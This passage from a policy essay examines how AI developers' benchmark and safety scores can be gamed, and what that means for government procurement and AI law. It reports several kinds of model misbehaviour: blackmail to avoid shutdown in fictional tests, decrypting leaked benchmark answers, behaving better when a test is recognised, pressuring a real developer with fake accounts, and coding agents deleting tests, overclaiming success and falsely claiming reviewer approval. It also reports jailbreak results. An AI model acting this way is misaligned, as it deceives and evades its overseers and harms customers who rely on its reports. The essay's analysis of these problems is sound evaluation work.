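Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. The first point is correct but doesn't answer the objection. The gap between the copies was probably due to chance, and a developer that publishes only the higher rating benefits from that chance. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized, but that doesn't affect the statistical argument.

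Choosing the highest-scoring variant can also bring real improvement. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points for the variants' true ratings and 10 points for the error from voting. The highest-scoring of 20 variants would then score about 50 points above average (1.87 × √(25² + 10²)), with about 43 of those points reflecting real improvement and 7 reflecting luck. If the variants were identical, the highest-scoring one would still score about 19 points above average purely by luck.

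Customers get any real improvement behind a higher score only if the developer sells them the variant that it tested. In April 2025, Meta released a different version of Llama 4 from the one it had submitted to LMArena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the "experimental" version ranked second there, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many users assumed that it was the public release, then noticed that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers. Meta had labeled the version as experimental, and LMArena's rules didn't expressly forbid customized models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out.

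In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. They also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised stricter rules, and added the public version of the model, which did much worse.

Those rules were meant to prevent confusion about which model had earned a rating. They didn't settle whether a developer could choose among private results, a practice Arena defended in its reply to the study. Singh and colleagues want every result to be permanently public and each developer limited to perhaps three private variants at a time. Without such rules, a developer can get the benefit of ratings shopping from a single rater by picking its best private result.

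### Training toward the test

A developer can also train a model on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Even a test that takes new questions from the public every day is somewhat predictable. Users repeated 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 word for word in January.

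Safety test scores can also rise without better behavior. Earlier Anthropic research found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of training older Claude models not to do this. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

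Other methods carried over to different situations. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though in the test the model faced the dilemma itself. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

A buyer who saw only the test score couldn't have told these methods apart. Pursuing a score does no harm if it leads a developer to a method that also works outside the test. Carmakers who strengthened the driver's side for the small-overlap crash test, for instance, did protect drivers. A buyer can check whether a method works more widely by testing the model on unfamiliar scenarios in a different format. Bosnjakovic, for example, found that newer models from four developers flattered users less than their predecessors. If that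 improvement also appears in tests the developers haven't seen, buyers have little reason to care whether a score motivated it.

A model can also find a test's answers by itself. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information online, and its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

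### Behaving differently during a test

Volkswagen is the standard example of deliberate cheating. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. It turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

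Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but a language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone deciding that it should, because its training text includes papers and articles about how researchers test AI. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

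That figure doesn't show how often the suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to showing this. In 43% of its test transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the company reported almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

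*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that measured the effect directly. Models were given a coding task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

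Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across peralice's benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But on a coding task that wasn't designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 exploited flaws in the grading, and peralice's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took only a few days and peralice calls it tentative, but it illustrates how a benchmark can exaggerate the difference between two models.

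A model that recognizes tests more often than another can rank higher even when both treat customers identically. Suppose two models misbehave in 30% of conversations they take to be real and in 5% of those they recognize as tests. Model A recognizes 90% of the test scenarios and Model B recognizes 20%. A's measured rate of misbehavior is 7.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%), and B's is 25%.

Real models do differ in how well they recognize tests, and the differences change quickly. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost zero to nearly the American level within a few months. The research lab Neo Research found this in tests of models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). A Chinese developer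 that rose in a behavioral ranking over that period might have risen partly because its models had become better at recognizing tests.

Recognizing a test can also make a model's score worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' choices in safety tests with comparable choices in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A wrong explanation moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

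This may explain why a single sentence stating that the benchmark measured behavior had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since it is a strong hint about the benchmark's purpose. Other evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a 2026 paper, cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little effect on open-weight models' answers. The paper also cites evidence that models can learn about tests during training and behave more safely when tested without mentioning a test, so counting such mentions isn't enough to detect this behavior.

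*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may also misbehave because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

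Good behavior is harder to interpret when the model recognizes that it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in these tests but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. The 25 experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* were also divided on whether scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence. In one case described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model had so often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, but a rater that must give every company a score can't decline.

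### Changing the line-up or the paperwork

When a ranking averages several of a developer's models, the developer can also improve its result by changing which models count. In the invented example of scattered models, Company B's three models gave in to pressure in 10%, 25% and 55% of conversations. If B stopped selling the third, its average would fall from 30% to 17.5%, and customers who moved to the other two would be better off. Renaming the third a "research preview" that the ranking didn't cover would lower the average just as much, but customers would notice no difference.

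Developers have an incentive to leave out a weak model, though nobody seems to have documented one doing so to improve its rank. In Bosnjakovic's tests of emotional flattery, Meta would rise from fifth place to third without its smallest model. Bosnjakovic kept it in because customers who want cheap answers will use such a model. Raters could also weight each model by how much people use it. If Company B's third model handled 80% of its conversations and the others 10% each, the weighted rate would be 47.5%, so hiding that model would be difficult to justify. Developers rarely publish usage figures, though, and a rater would have to trust or audit any they supplied.

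Companies can also raise their scores on practice indices by improving their documents without changing their conduct. Answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, for example, is one of ten indicators in one of the six domains of its index. If the indicators in that domain counted equally, moving from the lowest mark to the highest on this one would raise the overall score by about 0.07 points, as much as the gap between fourth and sixth place in December 2025. There is no evidence that any company answered for this reason, and the answers are useful because they give the institute information it couldn't otherwise get.

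The institute's reviewers also look beyond the documents. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked it down because Meta was enforcing an agreement that barred a critic from disparaging the company. They found that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were more reassuring than the companies' conduct. Human judgment makes an index harder for developers to game, but it makes the grades harder to reproduce, or to defend in court if a company loses a contract over them.

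### Secret and rotating tests

Keeping a test secret stops developers from training on its questions, and replacing the questions regularly limits the damage when they leak. But outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes, and a question may stay secret only until its first use, because developers can usually see what testers ask. Replacing all the questions makes it hard to tell whether a developer has improved since last year. A tester could keep some old questions for comparison, though developers may already have seen them.

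Keeping a scenario secret also doesn't hide that it is a test. The decoys that Bosnjakovic used to disguise the purpose of each question had no detectable effect on the scores. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests that developers remove details of specific tests from training data. Cam admits that the case for this rests mostly on intuition so far, and the companies being tested would have to cooperate.

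Secret tests can even make a score more misleading. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers, a regulator, investors, news media and 51 groups of customers. AI models played the developers, the regulator and the investors, while customers and the media followed fixed rules. Each developer had a level of ability in six areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. Over 40 rounds, each representing about a month, the developers decided how to divide their budgets and learned from their scores which abilities the 13 tests rewarded.

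The researchers compared each score with how satisfied the relevant customers were. When they replaced public tests with secret ones, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank for ten tests but widened for three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened for the same three tests in all ten runs.

This happened because the secret tests weighted abilities slightly differently. Suppose a public clinical test is weighted 65% medical knowledge and 35% reasoning. A model that scores 50 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning gets 60.5. If the secret version is weighted 45% knowledge and 55% reasoning, the same model gets 66.5, though it is no more useful to a doctor.

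Dave and colleagues had given the secret tests different weights from the published ones. In runs with simpler, rule-based developers, at least 93% of the change came from the new weights and almost none from developers responding to them. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how real companies would react to secrecy, and the researchers are unsure whether it applies to business purchasing, where buyers run their own trials. But it gives testers a practical reason to keep the secret version's content close to the published one, because the consistent widening disappeared when the two had identical weights.

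### Checking what customers get

University researchers helped expose Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval process. The equivalent for AI is to sample conversations from the live service. This would show how a model treats real customers, even if it recognizes every artificial test.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote code. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success. In one, the agent deleted a test that it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had converted the set of tests. Agents also evaded monitoring in about 2% of sessions, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved their work.

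Live sampling requires many sessions when failures are rare. To distinguish a developer with a 2% failure rate from one with 1.5%, a buyer would need about 10,800 sessions from each. The developers' customers would also have to be similar, since a developer whose users attempt harder tasks could look worse for that reason alone. Hospitals and law firms also can't hand over their conversations without protecting the people in them. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its tests and live use, which avoids sharing data but relies on the company to report its own results.

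A cheaper check after a contract begins is to repeat part of the original test on the service the buyer received. If the model originally passed 90% of the scenarios, rerunning 200 of them would almost always reveal a drop to 80%. This would catch a company that submitted one model and delivered another, but not a model that detects the test, since it would probably detect it again. Brundage and colleagues' second level of audit includes a similar check, but only a large contract could justify the expense of such an audit.

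Penalties can make such checks more effective. If a developer would gain $6 million by cheating and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than $60 million to make cheating unprofitable. If the chance is 50%, it must be more than $12 million. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, but prosecutors could show that its employees had meant to deceive regulators. They could not show such intent if a developer's model had learned by itself to recognize tests.

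A contract could instead entitle the buyer to a refund whenever the model behaves much worse in use than it did in testing, even if the developer hadn't intended the score to mislead. The developer would probably charge more to cover that risk. Penalizing evaluation awareness itself would be riskier, because developers would have less reason to look for it, and much of what buyers know about awareness in Claude models comes from Anthropic's own reports.

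## Should buyers use the scores to choose a supplier?

Buyers can reasonably use developers' scores to decide which models to test and what to ask suppliers. But once a buyer has tested the models on its shortlist, a developer's average score should rarely change its choice. Public buyers have less freedom to use the scores than private ones, because procurement law mostly requires them to compare what companies offer rather than how they behave in general.

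### How US agencies compare models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the US government, launched a platform called USAi in August 2025. Federal employees use it to try several companies' models before their agencies buy any. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said GSA tells users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025).

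Before listing a model, GSA checks it for unsafe output such as hate speech, measures how well it answers questions, and conducts *red-teaming*, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. Each agency then gets its own copy of the platform and decides how much risk to accept.

These scores describe models rather than companies, and an agency can check them against its own work the same day. An office that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, for example, could find that a model with a poor score for political bias does that job well.

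By April 2026, 15 agencies were using USAi and others were waiting for access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). GSA began charging for it in September. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), GSA's Ryan Palmer argues that USAi still saves agencies months because GSA handles the acquisition and testing that each would otherwise repeat.

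But GSA can't test every prompt and tool that an agency might add later. Its March 2026 agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could help. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the two will develop ways to evaluate models on employees' real tasks, guidelines for testing before deployment, and tools to measure performance afterward.

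### What suppliers have to disclose

Agencies also depend on what developers tell them. The main rules are in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum, known as M-26-04, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It carries out a presidential order against "woke AI" and covers every large language model an agency buys, except national security systems. Under the memorandum, models should be truthful, and developers shouldn't deliberately build in partisan judgments.

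Agencies must ask each supplier for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They don't have to ask for bias test results, but they can, and they can also ask how the developer ran the tests. Asking about system prompts, filters and any changes a reseller made would tell an agency more about the version it will use.

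A footnote in the memorandum allows an agency to use the disclosures to choose between bids only if its solicitation, the document that invites bids, includes relevant evaluation factors. Otherwise the agency uses them only to check that a model complies. An agency that wants to prefer the less biased of two acceptable models must therefore say so in advance, which makes it harder for officials to pick whichever test favors a company they already like.

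Comparing model cards would still be risky, because developers decide which results go into them and may have used different tests. An agency could instead name the tests and settings in its solicitation, or run the tests itself.

Individual departments can ask for more. In a 2026 letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the Department of Energy tells its contracting officers to set minimum levels of accuracy, require a plan for bias testing, and include evaluation criteria on "responsible AI and risk mitigation capability". A practice index might fit under those criteria, but so would the supplier's plan for managing the risks of the particular system it is selling, which is more relevant to the department.

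GSA has also written a contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause lets the government run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and stop using a model at any time. A supplier has seven days to report a change that makes its model materially more biased, less truthful or less well guarded. For a buyer worried about updates, these rights are more useful than a good average score for the company. The supplier can only report problems it notices, so the buyer should also use its right to test.

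The clause also lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) also quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who thinks GSA cut back its earlier language on unbiased AI because the requirement was unworkable "both technically and contractually". A buyer can much more easily defend a score for invented facts than one for ideology.

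### The Grok case

The US government's dealings with xAI's chatbot Grok suggest that safety findings can influence individual officials without deciding what the government buys.

In September 2025, GSA announced that any federal agency could use Grok until March 2027 for a total of 42 cents. In July, the Pentagon had given xAI, Grok's developer, a contract worth up to $200 million, and had given similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Earlier that year, Grok had posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages, apparently after someone added an instruction to its system prompt.

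In a report that reached senior officials, GSA staff wrote that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). They also thought Grok was too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, according to Futurism's summary of the Journal's reporting. GSA kept Grok off USAi, largely for safety reasons, even though officials had instructions to display xAI's logo there.

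GSA had said in a statement published by FedScoop that a model's absence from the government's testing platform shouldn't be read as "exclusion or a final determination". That was true of Grok. Employees couldn't try it there, but their agencies could buy it through GSA. The 42-cent offer was still on GSA's price list in late November 2026.

The Pentagon also had warnings about Grok. In November 2024, a classified National Security Agency review concluded that Grok had security problems not found in other models, including Anthropic's Claude. The finding deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok, people familiar with the review told The Wall Street Journal. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, whose team had circulated memos about Grok, resigned in early 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Most of this comes from anonymous sources,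 and outsiders can't examine the tests.

xAI, Grok's developer, received an F in the AI Safety Index in July 2026. On August 31, the Pentagon nevertheless added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a platform intended for more than 3 million military and civilian staff (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

The Pentagon's decision may not have been as careless as it sounds. GSA's staff were describing "unguarded configurations", whereas the Pentagon runs an approved version in its own environment. That version is cleared for sensitive unclassified data, but a system can store data securely and still flatter its users. Officials also found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games. A model that complies too readily might suit that job but be dangerous in a benefits office, so the Pentagon had a reason to judge Grok separately for each use.

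The price probably mattered as well. Suppose a tender gives 30 of its 100 points to price, in proportion to the lowest bid, and five to the AI Safety Index. If xAI bids $0.42 and Anthropic bids $1,000, xAI gets 30 points for price and Anthropic gets about 0.01. Anthropic's lead in the July index would gain it only 2.3 points over xAI. An introductory price can outweigh safety when safety carries a modest weight, so a buyer should compare the full cost over several years, including what it will pay after the offer ends.

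The government treated Anthropic, the company at the top of the index, very differently. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while xAI had agreed to all lawful uses. In early 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA removed the company from USAi and its main purchasing schedule, citing the President's directive but no test result. By October Anthropic was back, offering agencies a 40% discount, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

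So for a time, agencies could buy a model that GSA's own staff had criticized but not one from the top-ranked developer. Scores had little effect in either case because officials hadn't committed to using them. A solicitation that lists a safety test as an evaluation factor gives the test result more weight, since a losing bidder can challenge an agency that ignores the result.

### From a few models to a whole country

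CAISI tests individual models, but politicians may apply its findings much more widely. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. In simulations, some sent phishing emails or stole login details. When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

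A company choosing a model to read its customers' emails should take such differences seriously. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also quotes the US commerce secretary's conclusion that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", but tests of three models from one company can't show that this is true of every foreign developer.

CAISI's later results were more varied. In July 2026 it tested GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, another Chinese company. The model helped with cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Yet it appeared potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A buyer who had judged GLM-5.2 by DeepSeek's results would probably have expected it to be less robust.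 CAISI adds that anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's model, also from July, covered only hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show how the commercial versions compare. The assessment also doesn't cover whether Kimi K3 is easy to hijack, which would matter more to most companies.

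In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models with downloadable weights from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. As a way to predict behavior, such a rule has the same weakness as a developer ranking, but more severely, because it judges each model by an even broader group.

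Other arguments for the rule concern dependence and hostile intent. The chairmen warned that removing the models later would take years. A developer could also hide a weakness that no test finds, and a government might trust its own country's companies more not to do this. An excellent behavioral score wouldn't answer either argument. The rule's supporters should present these openly as security arguments, because a buyer who thinks the rule rests on test results may wrongly assume that any American model would do better.

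China's own tests show how much models from one country can differ. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published safety assessments of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It placed them in four risk levels:

| Risk level | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
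| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

Three companies' models filled four levels, so at least one company must have had models in more than one level. Buyers can't find out which company, because CAICT anonymized most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Developers may be more willing to submit their models if the results are anonymous, but buyers can't use anonymous grades to choose a supplier.

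For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July and planned to issue certificates and publicize the results. Certificates and public results would be more useful to buyers. But companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register, so the certified models may not be typical of what Chinese developers sell.

### What the law lets a public buyer score

American contracting officers judge both the company and its bid. They pass or fail the company on whether it is *responsible*. Federal law requires, among other things, enough money and skill to do the job, a satisfactory record of performance, and a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. An F from a nonprofit is not itself such a record, though the events behind it might be relevant. Proof that a developer had lied to a government customer, for example, would count for much more than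 a missing safety framework.

Agencies must compare bids using only the factors in the solicitation. One of these is usually past performance, or how well a company carried out similar earlier contracts. A developer that repeatedly broke an agency's software with unannounced updates could lose points for it, while one that has never had a similar contract gets neither credit nor blame. Past performance is a company-level rating that the law already recognizes, but it describes how the company treated its customers, which a practice index mostly doesn't.

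An agency may restrict competition only as far as its needs require. A minimum grade in the AI Safety Index would be hard to justify, because a company can miss it for reasons unrelated to the contract. The agency could more easily defend a limit on how often the offered model leaks personal data in a test.

Many of the detailed regulations are changing. The Department of Commerce's *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53* (2025), for example, is part of a government-wide overhaul of purchasing rules. But the principles above come from statutes, which agencies can't rewrite.

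The courts also limit how an agency can exclude a company. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government's measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it proper notice, as FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose any AI supplier it liked. An agency can therefore choose a competitor's model after comparing the two, but blacklisting a developer by name across the government carries a much larger legal risk.

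EU law is stricter about general conduct. Directive 2014/24/EU requires the criteria for awarding a contract to relate to what the buyer is purchasing. Its preamble rules out criteria about a company's general policies, such as requiring bidders to have a policy on social or environmental responsibility. In 2012, under an earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Dutch province that had required bidders for a coffee contract to meet a general standard of socially responsible business. But the court accepted that the province could give points for the coffee's fair-trade origin.

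A European hospital could give points to a model that rarely invents drug doses, but probably not to a developer for having a good plan for controlling superintelligence. The criteria may also cover how a company made that product, so the hospital might be able to give points for thorough safety testing of the model on offer. Some governments' rules for five-star cars easily fit this focus on the product, since the stars describe the car.

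European buyers can also exclude a company for grave professional misconduct or serious failures on earlier public contracts. Both grounds require evidence of specific events, and an average of letter grades would be a poor substitute.

### What private buyers look at

Private companies can use any ranking they like, but the limited evidence suggests that they care more about other things. The House chairmen found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their report is an argument for restrictions rather than a survey, so it can't show how common this reasoning is.

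Some buyers send suppliers a questionnaire. Many American colleges use a shared one called the HECVAT, which began with questions about security and now also covers AI. The answers concern the product the college might buy, but the supplier writes them, so the college needs to check them.

GSA's *Buy SI* advises federal agencies to start with the problem they want to solve, then test possible solutions with a small group of users before making a large purchase. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the site's current term for AI.) This advice would suit private companies too. The guide doesn't explain what to do when one company does better in the test but its competitor has the better reputation.

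### When the company's name stops mattering

A buyer in that position can combine the two kinds of evidence. Let *d* be the error rate that the buyer would predict from the developer's average, and let *t* be the error rate in the buyer's own test of the model. *V*d is the variance of the first prediction, which is large when a company's models differ a lot. *V*t is the variance of the test result, which is large when the test is short. The best estimate of the model's true error rate is

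(*V*d × *t* + *V*t × *d*) / (*V*d + *V*t)

The formula gives more weight to whichever figure is likely to be closer to the truth.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models to summarize patient records. From the developers' averages, it would expect Model A to make errors in 10% of summaries and Model B in 20%. In the hospital's own test, however, A makes errors in 16% and B in 12%. Assume that a model's true rate typically differs from the prediction by 5 points, so *V*d is 25. For an error rate of around 15%, the variance of a test with *n* summaries is about 15 × 85 / *n*, or 1,275/*n*. These are the estimates for tests of different lengths that give the same percentages:

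| Summaries tested per model | Weight on the test | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | A |
| 50 | 50% | 13.0% | 16.0% | A |
| 100 | 66% | 14.0% | 14.7% | A |
| 200 | 80% | 14.8% | 13.6% | B |
| 400 | 89% | 15.3% | 12.9% | B |

After 100 summaries, the hospital should still choose A, even though A did worse in the test. After 200 it should choose B, though there is still about a 36% chance that A is really better. After 400 that chance falls to about 15%.

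The choice changes when

*n* > (*G*/*g*) × 1,275 / *V*d

where *G* is the gap between the companies' predicted rates (here 10 points) and *g* is the opposite gap in the test (here 4). The required number depends heavily on how much one company's models differ:

| Typical distance of a model from its developer's prediction | Summaries per model before B becomes the better choice |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 355 |
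| 5 points | 128 |
| 10.7 points | 28 |

The last row uses the spread among one company's models in Li and colleagues' data on business emails. With differences that large, a hospital could overrule the companies' averages after an afternoon of testing. If each company's models were very similar, the hospital would need to test several hundred summaries. If the test had also favored A, the hospital would choose A regardless of the test's length, so the averages affect the decision only when they contradict the test.

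The published averages may also measure something other than errors in patient records. If a 10-point gap in flattery implies only a 5-point gap in summary errors, *G* and the number of summaries needed are both halved. A general score for good behavior therefore loses its influence sooner than a score for the same task.

When a test is less reliable, the company's name stays useful until the buyer has more test results. Suppose each model's style affects the grades from the AI judge differently, which adds a typical error of 3 points to each model's result. Grading more summaries doesn't reduce this error, so *V*t always includes its variance of 9. When *V*d is 25, B becomes the better choice only if *V*t is below 10, so the hospital would need more than 1,275 summaries per model instead of 128. The hospital would do better to have doctors check a sample of the judge's grades than to collect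 a thousand more summaries.

In a European tender, the hospital usually couldn't add the developers' averages to the bids' scores. After a good test with a few hundred summaries, it would lose little by leaving the averages out. They are more useful before the tender, when the hospital is deciding which models to try. If it can try only three of ten, it should mostly choose models from developers with good averages. It might include one from a lower-ranked developer if that developer's models vary widely, since one of them could be the best.

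A practice index can help the hospital prepare questions for its suppliers. If a developer loses points because it is unclear who can stop a deployment, the hospital can ask who would withdraw a faulty medical model and how quickly. It can then write the answer into the contract, along with a right to repeat its test before accepting an update, since an enforceable promise is worth more to the hospital than a slightly higher grade for the developer.

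## Should scores decide a developer's legal duties?

A developer's legal duties shouldn't depend directly on its place in today's rankings. The scores are too imprecise to reliably separate developers near any cutoff, and they don't measure how dangerous a developer's models are. A regulator could still use them to decide which developers to inspect first and how often, as long as every large developer has to meet the same minimum requirements.

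Lawmakers have mostly avoided using scores to decide developers' legal duties. Under the three American state laws on frontier AI, the EU's rules and the leading bill in Congress, whether a developer is covered depends on computing power, money or capability.

### What triggers duties now

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments with each new frontier model, regularly send the state a summary of risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

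New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives it the same thresholds as California's law but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. An earlier version had defined large developers by computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment defines them by revenue instead and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that businesses that only use or host other companies' models are exempt.

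Illinois's SB 315 uses these thresholds too, but it is the only one of the three laws to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the audit's results. The state can fine a developer for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, but a critical audit report doesn't give the developer any extra duties.

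The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate other models based on criteria such as their capabilities and number of business users. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

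| Law or bill | Training computation | Size of company | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵, or designation | No minimum | Not required by the act itself |
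| FRONTIER Act (proposed), large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Every year |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed), very large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Every year, plus a safety assessment at least every six months |

A developer's conduct matters under these laws mainly when it breaks them. A developer can face a fine for misleading the public about its safety framework, but good behavior does not change its duties.

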